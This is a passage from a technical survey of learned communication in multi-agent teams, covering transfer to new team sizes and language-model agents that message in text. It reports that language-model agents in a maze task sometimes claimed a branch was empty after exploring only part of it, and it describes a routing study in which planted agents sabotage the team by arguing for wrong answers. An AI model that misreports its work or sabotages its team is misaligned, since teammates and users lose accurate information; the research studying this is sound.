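In large teams, performance seems to depend most on whether the work splits into local groups, whether everyone needs the same information, and whether an agent's useful partners change.

In recordings of SCoUT playing Battle with 100 agents per side, Vora and colleagues found that the fighting split into several separate engagements. An agent needs to coordinate with the few teammates fighting beside it, and information from distant parts of the map seldom changes what it should do, so one message to one well-chosen teammate can be enough. The same is true in their pursuit game, where four pursuers can trap an evader in the open without help from the other 96.

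In the infrastructure tasks, by contrast, every agent benefits from knowing when the others plan to work, wherever their components are, because any step with maintenance incurs an extra charge. On the correlated task, the environment already gives all agents a common signal, which Deng and colleagues describe as updating after every inspection. Messages still raised the score from 24.8 to 43.8 with 50 agents, so the agents probably used them to time their repairs. A relay network suits this information because it reaches every agent, and the components wear out slowly enough for messages to arrive a few steps late. CommNet's averaging also suits it in principle, as the results on Adversarial Pursuit suggest, provided that training succeeds.

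The wind farm task seems to need little communication. A turbine's failure doesn't depend on the state of the other turbines, and each turbine's two agents can mostly manage their own parts. With 100 agents, teams scored 65.6 without communication and 66.2 with the best version of ExpoComm. Only CommNet's messages had a large effect, and they made performance worse.

Fixed links are a disadvantage when an agent's useful partners change. In Battle, agents move and die, so a useful teammate at one step may be far away or gone 20 steps later. Vora and colleagues give this as the reason static ExpoComm did worse than the one-peer version, whose links change at every step. But the one-peer links follow a fixed cycle, so they don't adapt to where the fighting is.

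The number of messages each agent receives may explain the gap better. In a team of 100, an agent in the static graph has to combine seven messages per step, while a one-peer agent receives one. Deng and colleagues found the same gap and suggest that the denser graph needs more experience to learn. Their system, SOPS, does adapt its links to the situation. It won 98% of battles with 100 agents, against 67% for the static graph that uses all of those links and 93% for the one-peer version.

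## How trained teams do with unseen team sizes and conditions

A team trained with ten robots may have to work with eight after two break down, and there may be no time to train a new team. The alternative is zero-shot transfer, which means running the trained policies in the new setting without further training.

### What ties a network to its training size

Most of the systems described so far train one network and give each agent a copy, so a larger team only needs more copies, as long as each copy's inputs and outputs keep the same shape. Receiver attention and CommNet's averaging both turn any number of messages into one vector of fixed length. IC3Net's gate has one yes-or-no output regardless of team size.

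Several selective designs don't carry over directly to a different team size. A SCoUT network trained with 100 agents has 100 recipient outputs, one for each agent, so no agent can send a message to a 101st. In a team of 90, ten outputs would point to agents that don't exist. Vora and colleagues train SCoUT directly at each size they test, and contrast this with earlier work that trained small teams and transferred them.

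*HiComm* depends on the team size because the receiver has $N-1$ outputs for choosing a teammate and its observation has one message slot per teammate, with zeros in all but one slot. CommFormer's table of links covers only the agents it trained with, so Li and colleagues left CommFormer out of their transfer test.

Selective messaging doesn't have to depend on team size. SOPS scores a link from the states of the two agents it connects, so the same network can score pairs in a team of any size. DCC's robots test their neighbours one at a time, so the number of robots elsewhere on the map doesn't affect the test.

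A network that can run with a new team size may still perform badly. Suppose a receiver in a team of five has learned to give the one useful message 90% of its attention. By the softmax formula used earlier for TarMAC, the same scores give that message 60% in a team of 20 and 22% in a team of 100, because the attention is spread over more irrelevant messages. Averaging and softmax weighting also produce the same result for four identical messages as for seven, so an agent can't use that result to count its teammates.

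### Small teams in larger battles

Li and colleagues trained teams in small Battle games and then had them play each other in larger ones, with 200 games for each pair of methods. ExpoComm and a version that replaced its exponential graph with random links both transferred well and did better than the other baselines. When each agent had only one link, ExpoComm did better than the random version.

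Part of the explanation may be that the number of messages each agent receives changes little in the exponential graphs. When a team grows from 20 to 64 agents, that number rises from five to six in the static exponential graph and stays at one in the one-peer graph. With broadcast, it rises from 19 to 63.

The random version keeps ExpoComm's message memory and auxiliary loss. Li and colleagues suggest that both versions transfer well because the loss ties their messages to the state of the whole battle. If so, training the content of messages matters at least as much as the choice of links. However, random links also spread information quickly. The nearest-neighbour method lacked both the loss and long-range links, so either could explain its weaker result. Training a nearest-neighbour team with the same loss would separate the two effects.

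Random links have a clear weakness when each agent receives only one message. If 64 agents each listen to one teammate picked at random, about 37% of the team has no listeners. In the one-peer graph, every agent always has exactly one listener.

The scoring hides the size of these differences. The method with more wins out of 200 counts as the winner, so 101 to 99 counts the same as 200 to 0. Two equally good teams would split the games 107 to 93 or more unevenly about a third of the time. All the methods had trained in smaller games, so the test ranks them but doesn't measure how much worse each played than it would have after training at full size. The test didn't include CommNet, so it doesn't measure how well broadcast transfers.

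### Five agents, tested as two to eight

Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, ran an early test that covers broadcast. Their agents move around a square two units wide. Each knows its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks, but learns about its teammates only from messages. There are three tasks:

- **Coverage.** There are as many landmarks as agents, and each agent must reach a different one.
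- **Formation.** The agents must form a regular polygon around a single landmark.
- **Line.** The agents must spread out evenly between two landmarks.

The agents exchange messages for three rounds per step and combine them with attention. Messages reach the whole team in one version and only agents less than one unit away in the other. The range limit is part of the channel and the agents don't choose their recipients, so the results are not evidence about learned selection.

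If the agents stood at random positions, just under half of their teammates would be in range. Each message has 256 numbers, so over three rounds per step, eight agents without a range limit send $8 \times 7 \times 256 \times 3 = 43{,}008$ numbers over point-to-point links. The limit would cut this by about half. On a shared radio channel, each agent transmits once per round with or without the limit.

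Agarwal and colleagues trained teams of five agents and tested the same policies on teams of two to eight. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Range | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (trained) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Unlimited | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Coverage | Limited | 84 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 74 |
| Formation | Unlimited | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
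| Formation | Limited | 1 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| Line | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |
| Line | Limited | 0 | 16 | 76 | 99 | 45 | 16 | 8 |

With eight agents, coverage succeeded 74% of the time with limited range and 41% with unlimited range. The limited-range agents probably did better because they had trained with a varying number of messages, from none to four. In a team of eight, they would still have four or fewer teammates in range about three quarters of the time, assuming random positions. Agents with unlimited range had always received four messages in training and now received seven.

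With six agents, by contrast, unlimited range did better than limited range in formation (91% against 34%) and in the line task. In both tasks, an agent's correct position depends on the size of the team. For example, five agents on a line are spaced a quarter of its length apart, while six are spaced a fifth apart. An agent that receives messages from the whole team can work out the new spacing more easily than one that receives them from half the team. In coverage, the landmarks mark the right positions at any team size, which is probably why coverage transferred best.

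A policy trained with fewer agents can do better than one trained at the final team size. On the coverage task, six limited-range agents trained from scratch succeeded in 5% of episodes, while the policy trained with five agents reached 99% with six. With unlimited range, training from scratch did better, at 93% against 83%. Agarwal and colleagues report one success rate for each case, with no spread between training runs, so the 5% may reflect one bad run.

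A transferred policy can also be a starting point for more training. In formation with unlimited range, a five-agent policy used with seven agents had a 21% success rate without further training and reached 100% after 300 updates, or about 1.2 million steps. Agarwal and colleagues also grew a team from three to five, seven and then ten agents, and the ten-agent team reached about 85% on coverage with either range.

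Small changes in team size may need no extra training. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), five agents used copies of a policy from a four-agent team. They earned 3.60% less reward than five agents trained from scratch for 50,000 episodes.

### Do messages help a team transfer?

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test how a version of their team without messages transferred. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Visibility-based Persistent Monitoring* (Chen, Baskaran and colleagues, 2020) compares transfer with and without messages. Its robots patrol a 50×50 grid, and each cell adds a growing penalty for as long as no robot can see it. In one version, every robot sends 128 numbers to all the others, and the receivers combine them with attention. In the other, the robots send no messages. Chen and colleagues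 trained both versions with 2, 4, 6 and 10 robots and tested each policy at the other sizes.

Messages made little difference to four robots that had trained as a team of four, with a penalty of 44.0 million with messages and 46.1 million without. When the four robots used a policy trained with ten robots, the penalty was 98.5 million with messages and 313.7 million without. A penalty of 313.7 million is about the same as for leaving a sixth of the map unwatched for the whole test.

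Chen and colleagues observed that ten robots can watch the map almost without moving. The policy probably transfers badly because four robots that behave the same way leave large gaps.

Four robots that exchanged messages learned to keep one robot in the centre while the other three circled it at even intervals. When Chen and colleagues ran the same policy with six robots, five circled, closer together but still evenly spaced. Robots without messages also learned to circle, but they didn't keep their spacing when the team grew. The researchers conjecture that messages allowed the team to learn a pattern that carries over. A robot could use them to adjust its distance from the next one, while a robot without messages has to rely on the timing it learned in training.

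This is good evidence that broadcast can help a team transfer on a task where spacing matters. It covers only small teams, and the average over ten test runs doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

### Training with many team sizes

Agarwal and Chen trained each policy at a single team size. Liu and colleagues instead varied the team while training COPA, drawing each one from a set of compositions that differed in the number of players and in what each player could do. Both the coach and the players use attention, so their networks accept any number of agents. On new compositions, coached players did as well as or better than players that could see everything.

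Liu and colleagues use a small example to argue that a team needs to learn about changes in its membership quickly. Each agent $a$ has a skill $c_a$ and chooses whether to do a job ($u_a = 1$) or not ($u_a = 0$). The team's reward is

$$R = \max_a (c_a u_a) + 1 - \sum_a u_a.$$

If the skills are 2, 3 and 5, the best agent should do the job alone, for a reward of 5. If an agent with skill 8 joins, it should take over, for a reward of 8. But if the old best agent doesn't know about the newcomer and also does the job, the reward is 7. When agents pass the news along a network, the news takes as many steps to spread as there are links on the longest route.

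The coach doesn't remove this delay completely. At the interval that worked best in the resource task, a player may wait almost four steps to hear about a newcomer. In a one-peer exponential graph of 20 agents, an agent hears about a newcomer within five steps.

Agents can also learn to handle new team sizes without exchanging messages. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) trains agents on a range of team sizes with the help of a central network, which compresses all the agents' observations into a few vectors and computes a separate summary for each agent. Each agent learns to predict its own summary from what it has observed so far. After training, the agents use these predictions without the central network.

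PC3D earned more reward than MAPPO and two other methods without messages on three benchmarks, both at team sizes seen in training and at new ones. Akman and Kucharski present it as an alternative to designs such as COPA, which need a coach with a complete view. PC3D can only work if an agent's own history reveals enough about the rest of the team. It also raises the standard for teams that communicate. Beating silent agents trained at one size doesn't show that messages are needed, so silent agents trained at many sizes would be a fairer baseline.

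### A different field of view

Conditions other than team size can also change, as when fog shortens how far a vehicle sees. Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Contrastive pre-Training for Inter-Agent Communication*, trained StarCraft teams with one sight range and tested them with others. Their system, TACTIC, first learns to communicate from recorded games. It takes the full state of the battle and hides from each agent everything beyond a randomly chosen sight range. One network writes messages from what each agent can still see, and another combines an agent's view with the messages it receives. Both are trained to make this combination match an encoding of the full state from that agent's position. Yu and colleagues then freeze both networks and train the agents' actions with QMIX. Each agent writes a message for every teammate, so TACTIC does not reduce the number of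 transmissions.

The table shows win rates in per cent for teams that trained with normal sight. Each figure is an average over nine settings, which combine three unit types with teams of 5, 10 and 20. QMIX-Att adds attention to QMIX, and NDQ trains agents to keep their messages short.

| Method | One fifth of normal sight | Normal sight | Five times normal sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACTIC | 31 | 60 | 37 |
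| QMIX, no messages | 9 | 62 | 5 |
| QMIX-Att | 9 | 59 | 6 |
| MASIA | 9 | 50 | 8 |
| TarMAC | 6 | 34 | 7 |
| NDQ | 5 | 28 | 6 |

The QMIX agents, which don't communicate, lost as much performance when they could see further as when they could see less. This is likely because distant units now appear in parts of the input that were always empty in training, which the network never learned to handle. MASIA and TarMAC also collapsed, so exchanging messages wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

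TACTIC kept more than half of its win rate in both directions. But its communication networks had trained on many sight ranges and none of the other methods compared had, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the messages from the benefit of varied training. Testing a QMIX team trained with random sight ranges would help to separate them.

TACTIC also doesn't outperform other methods in every condition its agents trained in. In the battles between Terran teams of 20, agents that trained and played with five times the normal sight range won 28% of games with TACTIC and 54% with QMIX. Yu and colleagues pretrained the communication networks separately for each map and team size, so they didn't test transfer to larger teams.

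### Unfamiliar teammates, lost messages and delay

Agents added to a team as copies of its network already use the team's message code, but agents from a different training run don't. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test that mixed agents from separately trained four-agent teams in Predator-Prey. The mixtures ranged from four agents trained together to four trained separately. Performance generally dropped with mixing, though agents without messages did only slightly worse.

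The drop could come from agents using different codes or from their different habits of moving and dividing up the work. Silent agents lost little, which suggests that different habits matter little here and that most of the drop probably comes from the messages. EC-LangGround, which grounds its messages in human language, lost about as much as a system with its own code. The language-based system LAMARL still performed best overall.

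There is less evidence on lost and late messages. Kim, Cho and Sung trained pursuers with random message dropout, and these pursuers still beat silent agents when half of the pursuers' links failed after training. Gao and colleagues trained a separate team for each typical delay, so their results show how well agents can learn to handle a known delay, but not what happens when the delay changes after training.

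None of these experiments trains broadcast and learned selection with the same algorithm and then tests both at new team sizes. Such a test would need a selective method that can score any number of possible recipients. For comparison, it would also need agents that don't communicate and teams trained at the larger size, and it would have to measure message traffic at each size.

The outcome is hard to predict because selective messaging could protect receivers from irrelevant messages in larger teams while making it harder for senders to find the right recipient. If every agent sends at most one message, each agent receives at most one on average, whatever the team size. Under broadcasting, each agent receives 19 messages in a team of 20 and 99 in a team of 100. But a selective sender that learned to choose among 19 teammates would have to choose among 99 in the larger team. If it picked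 recipients at random according to softmax weights, its chance of reaching the right one would shrink in the same way as the weight on a useful message does under attention.

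## Teams of language models that message in text

The agents described so far mostly exchange short lists of numbers, which a receiver can process with little more than some arithmetic. Agents built on language models can write to one another in ordinary text. The sender writes a message once, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), whether it goes to one teammate or the whole team. The extra work of a broadcast is in receiving it, because each recipient has to add the text to its context, the record of everything the model has read and written so far.

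If each agent in a team of 10 writes one 100-token message, the team writes 1,000 tokens in total. The team also reads 1,000 tokens if each message goes to one teammate, but it reads 9,000, or 900 per agent, if each message goes to all nine teammates. In a team of 100, each agent reads 9,900 tokens per round of broadcasts. A shared radio channel lets an agent reach every teammate with one transmission, but each teammate still has to read the message.

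The text also stays in the context for the rest of the task. If the context holds 32,768 tokens, one round of broadcasts in the team of 100 fills 30% of it, leaving less room for the agent's own work.

Only some studies of these teams train the models' messaging. Others give existing models a messaging tool and instructions, then record how they use it. Those results show how current models message, which may differ from what a team could learn through training.

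### s³: learning to message from a shared reward

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model with cooperative reinforcement learning. The agents have no assigned roles and all work at the same time. One tool sends text to a teammate or to the whole team, and another opens unread messages. When a message arrives, the recipient sees only a notice of who sent it. Skipping the message saves the computation needed to read it, but the agent has to make that choice without knowing what the message contains.

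The whole team receives one reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team generated}}{\text{tokens it was allowed}}\right).$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The penalty counts the tokens that agents write, including messages, but not the tokens they read. A broadcast is therefore penalized no more than a direct message of the same length, so the reward gives agents little reason to limit who receives a message.

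The algorithm runs eight separate teams on each problem and compares their rewards. Every token that a team's members wrote gets the same credit, which is the team's reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. If four teams succeed and four fail, each token gets a credit of roughly +1 if its team succeeded and −1 if it failed. A useless message in a successful team therefore also gets positive credit, and comparisons over many problems have to average out such errors.

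In the main task, each agent receives one private number from 1 to 99, written in words, and the team has to return all the numbers in ascending order. The sorting is easy, but no agent can do it without hearing from all the others. Jha and colleagues compared three learners, all starting from a model whose teams solved 1.6% of the test problems:

- **Team reward (s³)** reached 93%.
- **Imitation** trains the model to reproduce whatever its own successful teams wrote. It reached 35%.
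- **Individual reward** pays an agent only when its own list is correct. It reached 13%.

These figures come from one training run per learner, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

### From direct messages to broadcasts

At the start of training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. Direct messages often fail here because one agent rarely receives everything. If each of four agents sends its number to one random teammate, the chance that any agent ends up with all four numbers is 4/27, or about 15%. Agents can send more messages to fill the gaps, but they have to keep track of who knows what. If each agent broadcasts its number once, they can all have all four numbers.

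Under the team reward, agents switched to broadcasting partway through training. At first they repeated themselves, but by the end each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams. Messages shrank to about 41 characters, and agents almost stopped checking their inbox before sending their own number.

Jha and colleagues grouped the teams by how they communicated and compared success rates among teams that attempted the same problem at the same stage of training. The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between each group and the "conversational" teams, in which every agent sent a message and at least one message was direct.

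| Communication in the team | First half of training | Second half of training | Share of teams, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent never sends | −12.9 | −25.9 | 8% |
| Conversation | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Repeated broadcasts | +24.7 | +4.4 | 26% |
| One broadcast each | +30.0 | +6.9 | 48% |

The gap was largest under individual reward, where the success rate in the second half of training was 74 ± 11 points higher for teams that broadcast repeatedly than for conversational teams. But very few teams there broadcast repeatedly, and those that did fell into the pattern by chance rather than by assignment. Four agents that all happen to broadcast may also read their messages and follow the instructions carefully. The comparison rules out differences in the problem or the stage of training, but it can't separate the effect of broadcasting from that of these other habits. An experiment that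 forced some teams to broadcast and others to send direct messages would separate them.

The prompt may also have influenced the result, because it included an example of a broadcast but none of a direct message. Late in training, 23% of s³ messages still contained a sentence from that example. But the example alone doesn't explain the result, since untrained teams with the same prompt mostly sent direct messages.

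Individual reward failed because sending a number helps only the agent's teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent anything gave a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did send, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Each agent did better by waiting for the others to send, and many eventually stopped sending. Individual rewards had helped the cars in Singh and colleagues' Traffic Junction experiments, but those cars couldn't stay silent.

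### Larger teams and a search task

Jha and colleagues ran the trained policies in teams of up to 16 agents without further training. With eight agents, s³ still solved about 55% of the sorting problems, while imitation solved about 2%. With twelve, the lead of s³ over both other learners fell to 18 points, and with sixteen every method did poorly.

Context space can't be the main reason, because fifteen messages of 41 characters come to perhaps 150 tokens. The harder part is getting every number across without an error. If each transfer between two agents works 95% of the time, an agent has the complete set 86% of the time in a team of 4 and 46% of the time in a team of 16. Even in teams of four, most of the failures late in s³'s training came from agents that had received every number and then wrote one down incorrectly.

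Their second task was a maze of 391 rooms, in which any agent could find the exit alone and messages helped the team split up the search. Teams of four that could message found the exit in 90% of attempts, against 70% for teams trained without messages. That 20-point gap overstates the value of messages, because teammates trained without them tended to take the same first door, while agents trained alone spread out across the doors. The best of four agents trained alone succeeded 80% of the time, which leaves a gain of about 9 points that was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With eight agents, the gain was 0.5 points.

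The maze teams also learned most of their messaging by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained the model on examples from scripted explorers that broadcast every message, and this alone brought the teams to an 85% success rate. Reinforcement learning added about 5 percentage points. Without the scripted examples, teams of four found the exit 14% of the time, no better than four independent agents.

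The maze results also show a risk of broadcasting in text. Agents sometimes reported that a branch was empty when they had explored only part of it. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the branch with the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the other teams.

### TodyComm: learning who hears whom

Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026), in *TodyComm*, left the language models unchanged and trained a small network to choose the links between them. Six agents answer a question over four rounds, and after the first round they can read some of their teammates' answers and reasoning. In each round the network does the following:

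1. It reads a numerical summary of each agent's answers so far and those of its neighbours, and gives the agent a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. It drops agents with low scores.
3. It values each link at $c_i c_j$ and adds links from the highest value down, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed a limit on links per agent.

The network learns by policy gradient, based on whether the team's final answer is correct. It learns to select each message's recipients, but the agents don't learn what to write. As in MAGIC, the network has to collect every agent's output before it can choose the links.

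In every test, some of the agents sabotage the team by arguing for a wrong answer from the third or fourth round on. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Saboteurs among 6 agents | All links kept | TodyComm, trained with 6 | TodyComm, trained with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.9 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 46.6 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 64.7 | 64.1 |

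TodyComm used about 400 tokens per agent per round, compared with about 750 when every link was kept. The network trained with four agents lost almost no performance when it ran a team of six, and on a second set of questions it did slightly better than the network trained with six. It accepts any team size because it scores agents one at a time, though going from four to six agents is only a small increase.

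The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well honest agents cooperate. A single ordinary agent scores 70.6% on the same questions, which is only 1.5 points below TodyComm's team with two saboteurs and above the other teams. TodyComm also uses its scores to weight the agents' votes on the final answer, while the systems it was compared with count every agent's vote. Some of its advantage may therefore come from ignoring the saboteurs' votes rather than from routing messages away from them. Fan and colleagues leave tests with purely cooperative teams to future work.

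### Learning to hear from everyone

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment of the same name that splits the facts needed for a legal, financial, medical or software decision among several agents. In one experiment, Park and colleagues trained agents that take turns, with each speaker choosing the next. Messages go into a common transcript, so training changes who gets to speak. The researchers trained on financial problems, including some two- and three-agent problems from a set of long company reports, and tested on four-agent problems from the same set.

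The team's score on these test problems rose from 26% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs. In the run analysed, the share of problems in which every agent spoke rose from 63% to 83%, although the reward depended only on the final decision.

In a second experiment, a coordinator chose which agents to question. Training on one set of contracts raised the share of that set's validation problems on which it questioned every agent from 81% to 100%, and the score rose from 12% to 22%. On a different set of contracts, the trained coordinator still questioned every agent, but its ability to use the answers did not carry over, and the score barely rose (5.1% to 5.6%).

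Like the sorting task in *s3*, these problems give each agent a fact the team needs, so agents benefit from hearing from everyone. They don't test what a team would learn if most messages were irrelevant.

### Messaging by instruction alone

The remaining results come from teams whose messaging was not trained. Park and colleagues also used TeamGym to compare two ways of organising untrained teams. In a round robin, agents speak in a fixed order, and a separate model reads the transcript and makes the decision. In the other, a coordinator picks one agent to question each round and makes the decision itself.

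On 59 financial problems, the round robin's success rate was 17.8 points higher than the coordinator's when each agent held one of the needed facts, and 31.4 points higher when one agent held all but one of them. The coordinator didn't know which facts an agent held, so it asked about one and never heard the others. When the researchers replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute" and kept the same order of speakers, the round robin's extra advantage in the second case disappeared. *HiComm*'s agents also ask for what they need, but they choose from a fixed list of topics, whereas a coordinator that writes its own questions can leave out a topic it doesn't know about.

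Hearing from every agent can reduce a team's accuracy when some have nothing to add. In a set of tax problems, certain agents had documents to read but none of the needed facts, and they still wrote messages. The final decision was correct 21% of the time with those messages in the transcript and 69% of the time after the researchers deleted them. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages did harm because they were long or because they were misleading. Very short messages also reduced performance. In legal problems, raising the limit on a message from 32 to 128 tokens raised success from 55% to 79%, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

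In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave teams of coding agents a tool for messaging any teammate that was still working. A lead agent handed out work on rebuilding a program, and workers reported back when they finished. When teams used the strongest model and had detailed instructions on how to delegate, 84% of messages went to the lead and 4% passed between workers.

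More communication did not increase reward. Two of the three models did about as well with the messaging tool as without it, and teams of the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it. The comparison measures only the value of extra messages, because the lead already received each worker's final report. Samway and colleagues note that their set-up does not reward messaging and that the lead could still keep track of the whole project.

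Messages helped much more in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). Agents played 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules. Each agent played its own copy of the game and could write to a shared log, which works as a broadcast that teammates read when they choose.

Teams of five agents solved 8.0% of games on average, against 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. All of the teams' wins came from four games. In one of them, LP85, teams won 65% of the time, while 64 separate agents never won. Measured by the furthest level reached, communication helped in 18 games and hurt in 7, and the losses were small. The researchers used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer ones solve these games easily.

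They think sharing worked because a game confirms when a player has cleared a level, so agents can tell which discoveries to copy. Matching a team of five took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many output tokens. Separate agents did better than the team with small budgets, up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Output tokens are the ones an agent writes, so these comparisons leave out the tokens it reads from the log.

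A shared log or forum gets harder to follow as the team grows. If every agent posts ten 100-token notes and reads everyone else's, each reads 9,000 tokens in a team of 10 and 99,000 in a team of 100. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of different sizes a forum where every agent could post and read. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

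The amount agents had to read is only one possible cause. Agents also copied one another's best solutions, which can leave a large team exploring a single idea, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. Each team size above ten also had only one to five runs.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the amount of reading by replacing the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, so workers never heard from each other directly. On the three tasks they reported, these teams did worse than both forum teams and agents working separately. Workers had to wait for the manager, and they learned of each other's discoveries only if the manager passed them on.
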